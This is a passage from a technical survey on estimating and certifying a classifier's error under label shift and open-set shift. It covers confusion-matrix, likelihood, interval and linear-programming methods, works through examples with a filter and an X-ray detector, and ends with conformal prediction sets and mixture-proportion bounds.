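The first term in the brackets comes from sampling error in the confusion matrix. It shrinks as the labelled sample grows and is proportional to ‖w‖², which reflects the size of the shift. With two classes and no shift, ‖w‖² is 2. If pneumonia rises from 0.1% of patients to 5%, as the detector's output suggested in the hospital example, its weight is 50 and ‖w‖² is about 2,500. The second term comes from sampling error in the target predictions. It shrinks as the unlabelled sample grows and increases with the number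 of classes.

The theorem describes σ as the smallest eigenvalue of C, but the proof requires the smallest singular value. The proof bounds the norm of the inverse matrix by 2/σ, and the norm of an inverse depends on the length of the shortest vector that C can produce from a vector of length 1, which is the smallest singular value. For the filter, the smallest singular value is 0.376 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.39. The smallest singular value never exceeds the absolute value of any eigenvalue, so using the eigenvalue can make the bound look tighter than the proof allows.

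Even a perfect classifier can have a small σ, because its σ equals the smallest class share in the source. In the hospital data that share is 0.001, which multiplies the bound by a million. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when one can choose what to label and doesn't know the target mixture.

The bound is too loose to certify anything for the filter. With the constant of 80 from the proof, the theorem requires about 4,800 labelled items, and the tester has only 2,000. Even without that requirement, the bound on the length of the error in the weights is 2.7, although each of the two weights must lie between 0 and 2. The corresponding standard error is about 0.026. Part of the gap comes from the theorem's failure probability, which is far smaller than necessary. The theorem is useful for planning which data to collect, but a certificate needs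 intervals for the weights computed from the actual samples.

### Regularised estimates

When σ is small, inverting the estimated matrix can produce very large errors, including negative weights. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero when they retrain a classifier, and set every weight to 1 if the estimated σ is below a chosen threshold.

Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, handle the problem more gradually. They estimate the shift θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class if the mixture hasn't changed. If ν is the vector of predicted shares in the source, then Cθ = μ − ν. With hats for sample estimates, their method chooses the θ that minimises

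‖Ĉθ − (μ̂ − ν̂)‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where Δ is an upper limit on the error in the estimated confusion matrix. The second term penalises large shifts, so the estimate moves away from zero only if the data support it strongly enough. The final weights are 1 + λθ̂, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and scales the estimate down further when there are few target items.

Their error bound for θ̂ still contains 1/σ, with σ now correctly described as a singular value, but it doesn't require a minimum sample size. The number of classes no longer multiplies the target-sample term. The bound also depends on the length of θ instead of w, which makes it tighter when the shift is small.

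In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, errors in the estimated weights were up to ten times smaller than with earlier methods when the shift and the target sample were both large. With few target items, retraining with partially applied weights improved the classifier's accuracy by at least 10% over applying them fully or not at all. The best results came from setting the penalty to about a hundredth of its theoretical value, which weakens the guarantee by a factor of about 100.

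Shrinking the estimate is reasonable for training, where noisy weights can do more harm than slightly biased ones. It is risky for certification because it pulls the estimated mixture towards the source mixture. If 90% of target items are positive, the filter's true risk is 0.182, but with λ = 0.5 even perfect data would give an estimated share of 70% and an estimated risk of 0.146. A certificate based on shrunken weights would have to add an allowance for this bias.

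### Maximum likelihood and calibration

A confusion matrix discards the classifier's scores, so an item scored at 0.51 counts the same as one scored at 0.99. Likelihood methods use the full scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* treats confusion-matrix and likelihood methods as the dominant approaches to estimating the mixture with an existing classifier.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed the standard likelihood procedure in 2002. It requires a classifier that outputs a probability for each class.

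1. Assume that the target has the source mixture.
2. Use Bayes' rule to adjust each target item's class probabilities to the assumed mixture.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all target items, and take the result as the new assumed mixture.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the mixture stops changing.

The filter only flags items or lets them through, but the procedure still works if we replace each output with the share of source items with that output that are positive. This share was 97.6% for flagged items and 16.9% for unflagged items. The first average over the target is 0.2 × 0.976 + 0.8 × 0.169 = 0.331. Further rounds give 0.264, 0.241 and 0.234, and the estimate settles at 0.231. This matches the confusion matrix estimate, so any gain over that method must come from finer scores.

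*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the procedure converges to the true mixture under two conditions. The first is that the classifier is calibrated on the source, meaning that among source items given the same class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. With more than two classes, this must hold for the whole list of probabilities at once, so calibrating each class separately isn't enough. The second is that the confusion matrix computed from the scores is invertible. Likelihood estimation therefore still needs the separability condition, and it also needs calibration, which Black Box Shift Estimation doesn't.

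Poor calibration causes an error that more target data won't remove. Suppose the filter assigned a 99% probability of being positive to flagged items and 5% to the others, instead of the correct 97.6% and 16.9%. With a flagged share of 20%, the procedure would then give 0.203 instead of 0.231, however large the target sample. The error bound of Garg and colleagues therefore has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the target sample size, and another that is proportional to the calibration error.

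A tester can reduce the calibration error with held-out source labels. One common method, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adjusts the overall confidence of the scores and adds a separate correction for each class. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) calibrates on the same held-out items that the other methods need for their confusion matrix, so calibration needs no extra labels. The remaining error depends on the size of that sample and on whether this type of adjustment can calibrate the classifier.

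Garg and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data and two image collections, drawing 100 datasets for each size of shift. With calibrated scores, the likelihood method had between a tenth and a half of the mean squared error of the confusion-matrix methods, depending on the shift. When they ran the likelihood method on probabilities derived from the confusion matrix, as in the filter calculation above, it did about as well as Black Box Shift Estimation, which confirms that its advantage came from the finer scores. They cite earlier experiments in which the likelihood method did worse than the confusion matrix when the network's scores were not calibrated.

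These results favour likelihood for the best single estimate. For a certificate, the confusion matrix has an advantage because its entries are proportions, which have exact confidence intervals, whereas the likelihood bound contains unspecified constants and a calibration error that the tester can only estimate.

### Efficient inference

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) aims to estimate the mixture more precisely from the same data, using a method that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. On the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method consistently estimated the mixture better than the procedure of Saerens and colleagues, across different calibration methods and sizes of shift. The comparison concerns point estimates, so it doesn't show which method would give the lower certificate.

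Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate averages over the target population, which include the classifier's risk. For the risk, their estimator has the form

average over target items of r(x) + average over source items of w(y) · (mistake − r(x)),

where "mistake" is 1 if the classifier is wrong on an item and 0 otherwise, and r(x) is a prediction of the mistake from the input alone. If r were always zero, this would be the weighted sum of source mistakes from the first section. A good choice of r lets the unlabelled target items do part of the work and reduces the variance, and the second term corrects the errors in r.

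The procedure for estimating the weights starts from a guess, uses it to compute an estimate that converges to the truth, and can then use that estimate in place of the guess to get a more precise one. The first estimate converges even if the guess and the model that predicts labels from inputs are both wrong. If the prediction model also approaches the truth fast enough, the final estimator has the smallest large-sample variance of any regular estimator. The method also handles continuous labels, such as blood pressure. It needs a condition called completeness, which with a finite list of classes rules out the same kind of ambiguity as the invertibility condition.

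The guarantees of Lee and colleagues are asymptotic. They justify approximate confidence intervals for large samples, but they don't include a minimum sample size or a bound on the failure probability at 2,000 source items.

Another recent comparison of the Rogan–Gladen formula with alternatives is in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers. The formula's intervals were roughly ten times wider than those of the best alternatives when the test was right on 60% of each class. However, the comparison assumes that the labelled items are a random part of the target population. The share of positives among the labels then also estimates π, and the better methods use it. Under label shift, that share describes only the source, so the result may not carry over.

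Prediction-powered inference, one of the methods in that comparison, takes the flagged share in the target and subtracts the amount by which the flagged share exceeded the true share among the labelled items. For the filter, this gives 0.20 − (0.41 − 0.50) = 0.29. If label shift holds and 23.1% of the target is positive, this estimate is too high, and collecting more data will not correct it. Chen and colleagues leave label shift to future work.

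### Groups with different mixtures

Prevalence may rise in one part of a population and not in another. If the classifier's error rates also differ between the groups, the formula for the whole population can fail. Suppose that the filter's source sample contains equal numbers from groups A and B in each class, with the following made-up rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
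| Miss rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 in the source |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 in the source |
| Share of positives in the target | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Flagged share in the target | 0.099 | 0.298 | 0.199 |
| Target risk | 0.019 | 0.138 | 0.079 |

The target population is split evenly between groups A and B. An operator who ignores the groups sees the source error rates and a flagged share of about 20%. From these, the formula gives 22.9% positives and a risk of 0.061, but the true risk is 0.079. The label shift assumption fails for the population as a whole because group B makes up half of the source positives but 80% of the target positives.

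Asiaee and Aryan instead assume that label shift holds within each group, and let group sizes change too. The operator applies the two-class formula to each group separately, computes each group's risk, and averages the risks, weighted by each group's share of the target. In the example, this recovers the correct 0.079. Edwards and colleagues also recommend correcting each group separately when epidemiologists compare disease rates between groups for which a test has different error rates.

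The method needs group membership for every target item, as well as labelled positives and negatives from every group. Each group's prevalence estimate has its own denominator, the gap between the group's two flag rates, so a classifier that works poorly for one group gives a poor estimate of that group's prevalence. The finite-sample bound in Asiaee and Aryan therefore divides the target-sample error by the smallest gap in any group. The bound limits the error in estimating a fairness measure, the difference in flagged share between groups, and its constants are unspecified, so it doesn't directly certify the risk.

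In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the error in each group's estimated prevalence fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of unlabelled items. With about 500 unlabelled items per group, their method for equalising the share of items flagged in each group brought the difference between groups below 0.05. The confusion-matrix and likelihood estimates performed almost equally well. They recommend the likelihood estimate when the classifier's scores are well calibrated, and the confusion-matrix estimate when the model may be wrong.

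## Turning uncertain estimates into a bound on target error

The plug-in estimate of the filter's target risk, 0.062, is about as likely to be too low as too high. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives the usual one-sided 95% upper limit, 0.069. That limit relies on a large-sample approximation, so nobody knows its exact failure probability at 1,000 labelled items per class. Li and colleagues note that the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on hundreds or thousands of resampled datasets, is also approximate.

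Two methods give a guarantee at the actual sample sizes. Si and colleagues developed the first, and Li and colleagues published a tighter replacement in September 2026. Both start from the equation μ = Cw for the importance weights w, and put an exact Clopper–Pearson interval on every entry of the confusion matrix C and of the predicted target shares μ. Each of the K² + K intervals may fail with probability δ/(K² + K), so they all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. L_ij and H_ij are the low and high ends of the interval for C_ij, and l_i and h_i are those for μ_i. The remaining task is to find the weights compatible with all the intervals.

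### Interval Gaussian elimination

Gaussian elimination is the standard way to solve a set of linear equations. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others until the last equation has a single unknown, solves that one, and substitutes the answer back into the rest. With two classes, the solution is

w₂ = (μ₂ − C₂₁μ₁/C₁₁) / (C₂₂ − C₂₁C₁₂/C₁₁),

w₁ = (μ₁ − C₁₂w₂) / C₁₁.

Si and colleagues carry out the same steps with intervals in place of numbers. At each step they combine whichever ends make the result as small as possible, and then whichever make it as large as possible. For example, the low end of the numerator of w₂ is l₂ − H₂₁h₁/L₁₁, because a large subtraction makes the result small. To get the low end of w₂, they divide this by the high end of the denominator. If the original intervals contain the true values, every later interval does too, and so the final intervals contain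 the true weights. (The printed rule for updating μ has a wrong subscript in the subtracted term, which Li and colleagues correct in their restatement.)

The method divides by the diagonal entries, so their low ends must stay positive throughout the calculation. The basic version also requires the low ends of the other entries and of μ to stay at or above zero, and the algorithm returns nothing if they don't. Si and colleagues show how to drop this second requirement, but the intervals become wider. They expect a classifier that is accurate on every class to meet the first requirement. The filter with reversed outputs from the previous section fails it even though its confusion matrix is invertible, because elimination produces a negative diagonal entry. The operator can fix this by swapping the names of the two outputs.

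The resulting intervals are valid but wider than necessary, as a two-class example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose the intervals are 0.3 to 0.4 for C₁₁, 0.1 to 0.2 for C₁₂, 0 to 0.1 for C₂₁, 0.4 to 0.6 for C₂₂, 0.6 to 0.7 for μ₁ and 0.3 to 0.4 for μ₂. The low end of the numerator of w₂ is 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7/0.3 = 0.067, and the high end of the denominator is 0.6 − 0 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.6, so elimination gives a lower limit of 0.111. No single matrix gives this limit, because the numerator uses C₂₁ = 0.1 and C₁₁ = 0.3 while the denominator uses C₂₁ = 0 and C₁₁ = 0.4. If each entry must have one value throughout, the smallest possible w₂ is 0.118.

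### Constraints instead of inversion

Li and colleagues avoid solving the equations. They keep every set of non-negative weights that satisfies, for each predicted class i,

Σ_j H_ij w_j ≥ l_i and Σ_j L_ij w_j ≤ h_i.

For given weights, the share of target items assigned to class i can be anywhere from Σ_j L_ij w_j to Σ_j H_ij w_j. The two inequalities require this range to overlap the interval for the observed share. For the filter, we treat the 2,000 source items as one random sample and use six Hoeffding intervals with δ = 0.05 in total. A target with 40% positives would have a weight of 0.8 for positives. The filter would then flag at least 0.363 × 0.8 = 29% of the target items, but the upper limit of the interval for the flagged share is 22.3%, so the method rules out that weight.

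Any weights that pass this test are compatible with the intervals. If the two ranges for class i overlap, gradually raising the entries in row i from their low ends to their high ends will at some point bring the predicted share inside the interval for μ_i. Each row has its own entries, so the rows can be adjusted independently. The region therefore contains exactly the weights that some matrix and some predicted shares within the intervals could produce. Li and colleagues note that their result matches a 1964 theorem of Oettli and Prager, restricted to non-negative solutions.

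The region is never wider than the result of elimination, because the elimination intervals must contain every solution that the original intervals allow, and the region contains only those solutions. A tester who wants a separate interval for each weight can minimise and maximise that weight over the region, which takes 2K linear programs. The resulting intervals form the smallest box around the region, so this box lies inside the one from elimination whenever elimination gives an answer.

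For the filter, linear programming narrows the interval for the weight of the positives only slightly, from 0.207–0.615 by elimination to 0.212–0.615. The improvement grows quickly with the number of classes, because elimination then reuses each entry many more times. In simulations with 2 to 500 classes, Li and colleagues found that elimination intervals were on average about 1.2 times as long as linear programming intervals with 2 classes and nearly 2,000 times as long with 200 or more. Linear programming added little computing time. It took 0.046 seconds with 100 classes and 1.72 seconds with 500, compared with 0.030 and 0.263 seconds for elimination.

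The region is the best possible only for the given intervals. It does not account for the fact that all the entries of C add up to 1, as do all the entries of μ. Doing so could shrink the region, but Li and colleagues show that the smaller region can have curved edges, which linear programming cannot handle.

They also bound the region's diameter, meaning the largest difference in any one weight between two points in the region. Let A be the size of the inverse of the matrix of low ends, measured by its largest row sum of absolute values. Let D be the largest row sum of the interval widths H_ij − L_ij, let h be the largest h_i, and let d be the width of the widest interval for a predicted share. If the matrix of low ends is invertible and AD is less than 1, the diameter is at most

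A²Dh / (1 − AD)² + Ad / (1 − AD).

The condition AD < 1 guarantees that every matrix within the intervals is invertible. The condition fails when the classifier separates the classes poorly or the labelled sample is small, and the bound grows without limit as AD approaches 1. For the filter, AD is 0.41 and the bound is 2.86, but the widest range of either weight is only 0.47. Neither weight can exceed 2, so the bound is not useful for the filter. It is more useful for deciding what data to collect when there are many classes. If the intervals are Hoeffding intervals and the smallest singular value of the low-end matrix is at least a constant divided by the number of classes K, the first term is of order K⁴/√n and the second of order K^(3/2)/√m, apart from a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of labelled source items and m the number of unlabelled target items, so the need for labelled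 data grows much faster with the number of classes than the need for unlabelled data.

### A linear program for the target risk

Intervals for the weights do not yet bound the risk. The following linear program for a classifier's risk is derived here from the constraints of Si and colleagues and Li and colleagues, but neither group gives the program itself.

Let z_ij be the share of target items that belong to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. Under label shift z_ij = C_ij w_j. The product of two unknowns isn't linear, but treating z_ij as an unknown of its own removes the difficulty. The certificate is the maximum of

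Σ z_ij over all i ≠ j

subject to

L_ij w_j ≤ z_ij ≤ H_ij w_j for every i and j,

l_i ≤ Σ_j z_ij ≤ h_i for every i,

with non-negative weights and all the z_ij adding up to 1. The objective is the target risk, since it adds up every kind of mistake. If all the intervals hold, the true z_ij and w_j satisfy the constraints, so the maximum is at least the true risk. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

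With the six intervals above, the program gives 0.131 for the filter. But the tester collected exactly 1,000 items of each class, so it is more natural to use intervals for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The target shares of the classes then replace the weights. Within each class the shares of flagged and unflagged items must add up to that class's target share, which is still a linear constraint. Only three intervals remain, each with a failure probability of 0.05/3. The two-sided Hoeffding intervals are:

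- 0.151 to 0.249 for the miss rate b;
- 0 to 0.069 for the false-alarm rate a;
- 0.178 to 0.222 for the flagged share.

With two classes, we can solve the program by hand. The risk is πb + (1 − π)a, which is at most 0.069 + 0.18π. The flagged share gives a second limit. It equals the share of positives, π, minus the missed positives, plus the false alarms. The risk is the missed positives plus the false alarms, so it equals the flagged share minus π plus twice the missed positives. That is at most 0.222 − π + 2 × 0.249π, or 0.222 − 0.502π. The first limit rises with π and the second falls, so the certificate is their value where they meet, which is 0.109 at π = 0.224.

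The more obvious method is to bound π first and then combine that bound with the limits on a and b. The largest possible π is 0.222 / (1 − 0.249) = 0.295, so the risk is at most 0.069 + 0.18 × 0.295 = 0.122. This bound is valid but looser, for the same reason that elimination is. π can be 0.295 only if the filter has no false alarms, while the risk formula assumes a rate of 0.069.

Exact binomial intervals tighten both bounds:

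| Method | Hoeffding intervals | Exact binomial intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class error, for any mixture | 0.243 | 0.226 |
| π, a and b bounded separately | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Joint linear program | 0.109 | 0.082 |

The flagged share rules out a target made up mostly of positives, so the unlabelled data lower the Hoeffding certificate from 0.243 to 0.109 without any assumed cap on the share of positives. The exact intervals help mainly by lowering the upper limit on the false-alarm rate from 0.069 to 0.033, which matters because most target items are negative.

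The joint Hoeffding bound is 0.048 above the plug-in estimate. About 0.029 of this comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, 0.014 from the miss rate and 0.005 from the flagged share. Unlimited unlabelled items, all else equal, would lower the certificate only to 0.104. If the tester instead had 10,000 labelled items per class with the same observed error rates, it would fall to 0.080. Because the argument with two limits uses only the upper ends of the intervals, one-sided Hoeffding limits are enough, and they lower the certificate from 0.109 to 0.106.

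As a baseline in their experiments, Si and colleagues use a cruder bound, the largest importance weight multiplied by the source risk. For the filter, the three intervals allow π to be as low as 0.140, so the weight of the negatives can reach 1.72. Multiplying this by the test score of 0.11 gives 0.19, before any allowance for sampling error in the score. This bound weights every mistake as if it came from the class whose share grew most, but most of the filter's mistakes are missed positives, and positives became rarer.

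### Rare source classes, unbounded regions and empty ones

If a class is rare in the source, the interval for its weight is wide. In the hospital example, the detector was right on all 10,000 source X-rays, ten of which showed pneumonia. Suppose it flags 250 of 5,000 January X-rays. The estimated weight for pneumonia is 50, but with exact intervals the weight could be as high as about 160, because ten cases give only a rough estimate of pneumonia's share of the source.

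The region may lack an upper limit for some class, but Li and colleagues show that this can happen only if every low end L_ij in that class's column is zero. With exact intervals, the class must have no source items, since a single item gives a positive low end. With Hoeffding intervals, the low ends can all be zero even when the class has many source items, because the intervals don't narrow for small proportions. For example, with two classes, 10,000 source items and δ = 0.05, they are all zero for any class that makes up less than about 1.7% of the sample.

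Li and colleagues replace these zeros with a tiny positive number and cap every weight at 500. The region was never unbounded in their experiments, and they saw no harm from the cap. For a certificate, however, the cap is an extra assumption. Any class that makes up less than 0.2% of the source can have a weight above 500. Pneumonia made up 0.1% of the hospital data, so its weight exceeds 500 in any target where more than half the patients have it.

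The program for the risk doesn't need a cap, because the target shares add up to 1. It can also give a useful bound when the weight is very uncertain. With one-sided exact limits, the detector's miss rate is at most 0.336, its false-alarm rate at most 0.0004 and the flagged share in January at most 0.057. The joint bound on the risk is then about 0.029, compared with 0.259 for an arbitrary mixture without the January X-rays. Ten source cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but the flagged share is low enough that few of the January patients can have pneumonia.

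The region can also be empty. Li and colleagues then set the weight of the offending class to zero, as is done for negative point estimates. An operator who wants a certificate should withhold it instead. If label shift holds, the region can be empty only when at least one interval misses its true value, which has probability at most δ. An empty region is therefore evidence against label shift. The flagged share of 90%, which gave an impossible point estimate earlier, also makes the region empty, because its interval starts at 0.878 and even a target of only positives could reach at most 0.849.

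### Prediction sets with uncertain weights

Both methods were designed for prediction sets. A conformal prediction set includes every label whose score, a measure of how badly it fits the input, is below a threshold. Without label shift, the tester chooses the threshold so that the true labels of roughly 90% of labelled source items score below it. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adapts this to label shift by weighting each source item by its class's importance weight. If the weights are exactly right, the sets contain the true label of a new target item with probability at least 90%, for any sample size.

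With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage approaches 90% as the samples used to estimate the weights grow. The proof also requires that the weighted share of scores doesn't jump at exactly 90%. If it does, a tiny error in the weights can move the threshold from one score to the next, and more data won't settle which of the two it lands on. In their experiment on wine-quality data, prediction sets with the true weights came close to the intended coverage, and sets with estimated weights fell slightly short.

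Recent applications still use point estimates of the weights. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) estimates them by three methods, including Black Box Shift Estimation, and recovers the desired coverage on its test data. In *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also on molecular properties, every method lost some coverage under stronger shift because of errors in the estimated weights. Recovering coverage on one dataset doesn't establish how often such a method will fail on another.

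Li and colleagues compute the threshold for every set of weights in their region and use the largest. If the region contains the true weights, the resulting prediction sets are at least as large as those for the true weights. A prediction set can therefore miss the true label only if the region excludes the true weights, which has probability at most δ, or if the ordinary conformal method fails, which has probability at most α. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − δ. Like the guarantee for the drone's alarm system, this holds on average over repeated samples.

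Finding the largest threshold over the region can take too long. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used the largest threshold among 1,000 random points in the region, which loses the guarantee because it can be too low. They could instead compute the threshold exactly for the box surrounding the region, which keeps the guarantee but gives larger sets.

Si and colleagues instead give a guarantee of the same form as a certificate. They adapt a method for covariate shift from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021). When the weights are known, the method uses rejection sampling, keeping each source item with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. The kept items behave like labelled draws from the target, so an exact binomial limit applies to their error rate.

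The same bound works for an ordinary classifier, which is a prediction set with one label. If the source were a random sample with equal class shares and the filter's weights were exactly 0.462 for positives and 1.538 for negatives, the tester would keep all the negatives and about 300 of the positives. These 1,300 items would include about 80 mistakes, and the exact 95% upper limit on the risk would be about 0.074. When the weights are uncertain, Park and colleagues use the worst result for any values within the weights' intervals. They obtain those intervals with a heuristic under covariate shift, while the elimination method of Si and colleagues gives provably valid intervals under label shift.

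Calibrating prediction sets separately for each class avoids the weights. But as Podkopaev and Ramdas point out, it divides the labelled data into K parts. It also requires coverage within each class, even those that hardly occur in the target. On heart data, Si and colleagues found that a version of this method produced larger sets on average than their own. The filter had the same trade-off, since its certificate for any mixture was more than twice as large as the one that used the unlabelled items.

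### Experiments under label shift

Both groups tested their methods by resampling real datasets in different class proportions. Label shift then holds by construction, so the experiments test how the methods handle sampling error.

Si and colleagues used health survey data on heart attacks, photographs from CIFAR-10, news articles and chest X-rays, with 100 repetitions for each setting. They set δ to 0.0005 so that all 100 repetitions should meet the error limit with probability about 95%. Some of the shifts were large:

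| Dataset | Classes | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart survey | 2 | 94% and 6% | 63.6% and 36.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% each | one class at 40%, the others at 6.7% |
| News articles | 4 | one class at 7.7% | that class at 62.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 6 | one class at 4.5% | that class at 44.5% |

Their method met its guarantee in every experiment. A version that treated the estimated weights as exact failed to meet it in some, including those on the heart and chest X-ray data. The baseline that multiplies the source risk by the largest weight also met the guarantee, but usually with larger sets. When the shift was small and data were limited, their method and this baseline gave sets of similar size. Both were very conservative on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Si and colleagues attribute this partly to the union bound, which divides δ by 10,101, and partly to the extra width from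 elimination.

Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison on news articles, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and N24News, a collection of articles with images in 24 categories. They trained ten classifiers for each dataset and tested 56 combinations of shift and sample size, 1,000 times each. The source classes were nearly balanced, and they estimated the weights from samples of 1,000 to 8,000 items. In the two most extreme shifts, one class typically made up 94% to 99% of a ten-class target. They set δ to 0.0002 and aimed for 90% coverage.

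Linear programming gave shorter intervals than elimination on all four datasets. The full region filled only a small fraction of the box around it, because the box allows combinations of weights that the constraints forbid. On N24News, prediction sets built from point estimates of the weights fell below 90% coverage under the two most extreme shifts. Sets built from the region, with its threshold approximated at random points, stayed above 90% and were only slightly larger than sets built from the true weights. Sets built from either box also stayed above 90% but were much larger.

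In a simulation with five classes, the guarantee required smaller prediction sets as more data was used to estimate the weights. Sets built from the region averaged 1.85 labels and covered the true label 94% of the time with 50 items, compared with 1.64 labels and 90.5% with 100,000 items. Sets built with the true weights averaged 1.62 labels and had 90% coverage. Sets built from point estimates also had close to 90% coverage at every sample size, so ignoring the uncertainty doesn't always cause a visible failure. These guarantees don't apply if the label shift assumption fails, as it did when Li and colleagues tested driving images from two cities and simulated classes whose spread changed.

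## Target classes that the source lacks

Every bound so far assumes that each class in the target also occurs in the source. This assumption fails when a new disease reaches a hospital. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, give the example of a face-recognition system that is trained on authorised staff but will also be used on visitors and intruders. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of classes gets every member of a novel class wrong, because the right answer isn't on the list. A binary filter may still classify a new kind of positive item correctly, but the source data can't show how often. A certificate therefore has to allow for an error rate of 1 on novel items, and the operator needs an upper limit on their share of the target.

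Let F be the distribution of all target inputs, H the distribution of those from known classes, and G the distribution of those from novel classes. Then

F = κH + (1 − κ)G,

where κ is the known share of the target and 1 − κ is the novel share. The tester has samples from F and H but none from G. Statisticians call the problem of finding κ from these two samples mixture proportion estimation. For now, suppose that the known classes keep their source proportions, so that the source inputs are a sample from H.

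### A minimum novel share, but no maximum

Suppose an input can take only two values. Known items take each value half the time, so H = (0.5, 0.5), and the target has F = (0.65, 0.35). At least three explanations fit:

| Known share κ | Distribution G of the novel items | Novel share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (1, 0) | 30% |
| 0.4 | (0.75, 0.25) | 60% |
| 0 | (0.65, 0.35) | 100% |

Each row reproduces F exactly. In the second row, for instance, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. More data wouldn't help choose between the rows, because the example already treats F and H as known.

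A known share of 0.8 is impossible, because G would then need a probability of −0.25 for the second value. The general limit follows from the mixture equation. For any region A of inputs,

F(A) = κH(A) + (1 − κ)G(A) ≥ κH(A), and therefore κ ≤ F(A)/H(A).

Here the second value gives 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Let κ* be the lowest such ratio over all regions. Jain, White and colleagues (2016) prove in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that every positive κ up to κ* fits the data. This follows from solving the mixture equation for G, which gives G = (F − κH)/(1 − κ). Its probabilities always add up to 1, and none is negative as long as κ is at most F(A)/H(A) for every region A.

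The tester can therefore certify a lower bound on the novel share. Suppose 500 of 1,000 source items and 1,750 of 5,000 target items fall in a region that the tester chose in advance. With δ = 0.05 split between two one-sided Hoeffding limits, H(A) is at least 0.457 and F(A) is at most 0.369. The known share is then at most 81%, so at least 19% of the target is novel.

If the tester searches for the best region in the same data, the limits have to hold for all the candidates at once. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, describe a bound that does this. It adds an allowance to the observed F(A), subtracts another from the observed H(A), and takes the lowest ratio. Each allowance is

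3√((V ln(n + 1) − ln(γ/2)) / n),

where n is the sample size, γ is the failure probability, and V is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the family of regions is. Intervals on a line have V = 2. With 1,000 source items and 5,000 target items, the allowances are about 0.4 and 0.2, so the region in the example would no longer show anything. It takes less data to choose the region on one half of the samples and compute the limits on the other half. One way to find a promising region is to train a second classifier to tell target items from source items and take the inputs that it most confidently assigns to the source.

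When the known classes occur in unknown proportions, the same argument works if we use the region's smallest probability under any known class. At its observed error rates, our filter leaves at least 20% of each known class unflagged. If it flagged 90% of the target, 10% would be unflagged, so known items could make up at most half of the target. After allowing for sampling error, this limit rises to 0.119/0.157 = 0.76, which certifies that at least 24% of the target is novel. The earlier sections treated a flagged share of 90% as evidence against label shift, and a novel class is one possible cause. The operator actually observed a flagged share of 20%, which is compatible with there being no novel items.

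A risk certificate needs a maximum novel share, which can't be derived from the data alone. Without that maximum, κ = 0 is always possible and the only valid certificate is 1. Not knowing the novel share also limits training. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, study a learner that has labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture. If no available classifier is perfect and the learner doesn't know the class proportions, it can in general only get close to the lowest achievable error multiplied by the ratio of the larger class share to the smaller. They prove that no learner can guarantee a better factor. The factor is 2.3 when the classes make up 70% and 30% of the population, and 19 when they make up 95% and 5%.

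### Irreducibility

To choose one row of the table, the tester has to restrict G. In 2010, Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed the weakest of the usual restrictions, which is that G is irreducible with respect to H. This means that G can't equal γH + (1 − γ)G′ for any γ above zero and any distribution G′, so no share of the novel items has the same distribution as the known items. In the example, (0.75, 0.25) is an equal mixture of H and (1, 0), so it isn't irreducible. Only (1, 0) is, so the known share must be 0.7. In general, irreducibility implies κ = κ*.

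Two normal distributions with the same variance and different means are irreducible with respect to each other. If their variances differ, G is irreducible with respect to H only when H has the larger variance. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) states this condition correctly. Blanchard and colleagues reverse it in one remark, although their own worked example agrees with Sanderson and Scott. Suppose the known items have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the novel items have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The lowest ratio of the novel density to the known density is then 0.42, so up to 42% of the novel class could be indistinguishable from known items. If the true novel share is 30%, a method that relies on irreducibility will estimate 17%, however much data it gets. If the novel mean is 6 instead of 1, only about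 0.1% of the novel class could be indistinguishable from known items, and the error is negligible.

Assuming irreducibility means choosing the explanation with the fewest novel items among all those that fit the data. If the assumption is wrong, the true novel share is always larger than the estimate, so the certificate allows too little for novel items and may understate the classifier's error.

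Even when irreducibility holds, it doesn't give a finite-sample certificate. Blanchard, Lee and Scott constructed an estimator that converges to κ* for every F and H, but also proved that no estimator can converge at a fixed rate for all of them. Suppose that one known item in a million falls in some region and no target item ever does. Then κ* is 0, and under irreducibility the whole target is novel. But a sample of a few thousand items would almost certainly include none from that region, so it would look the same as if the region didn't exist. A lower bound on κ that is valid in every such case would therefore have to stay close to zero.

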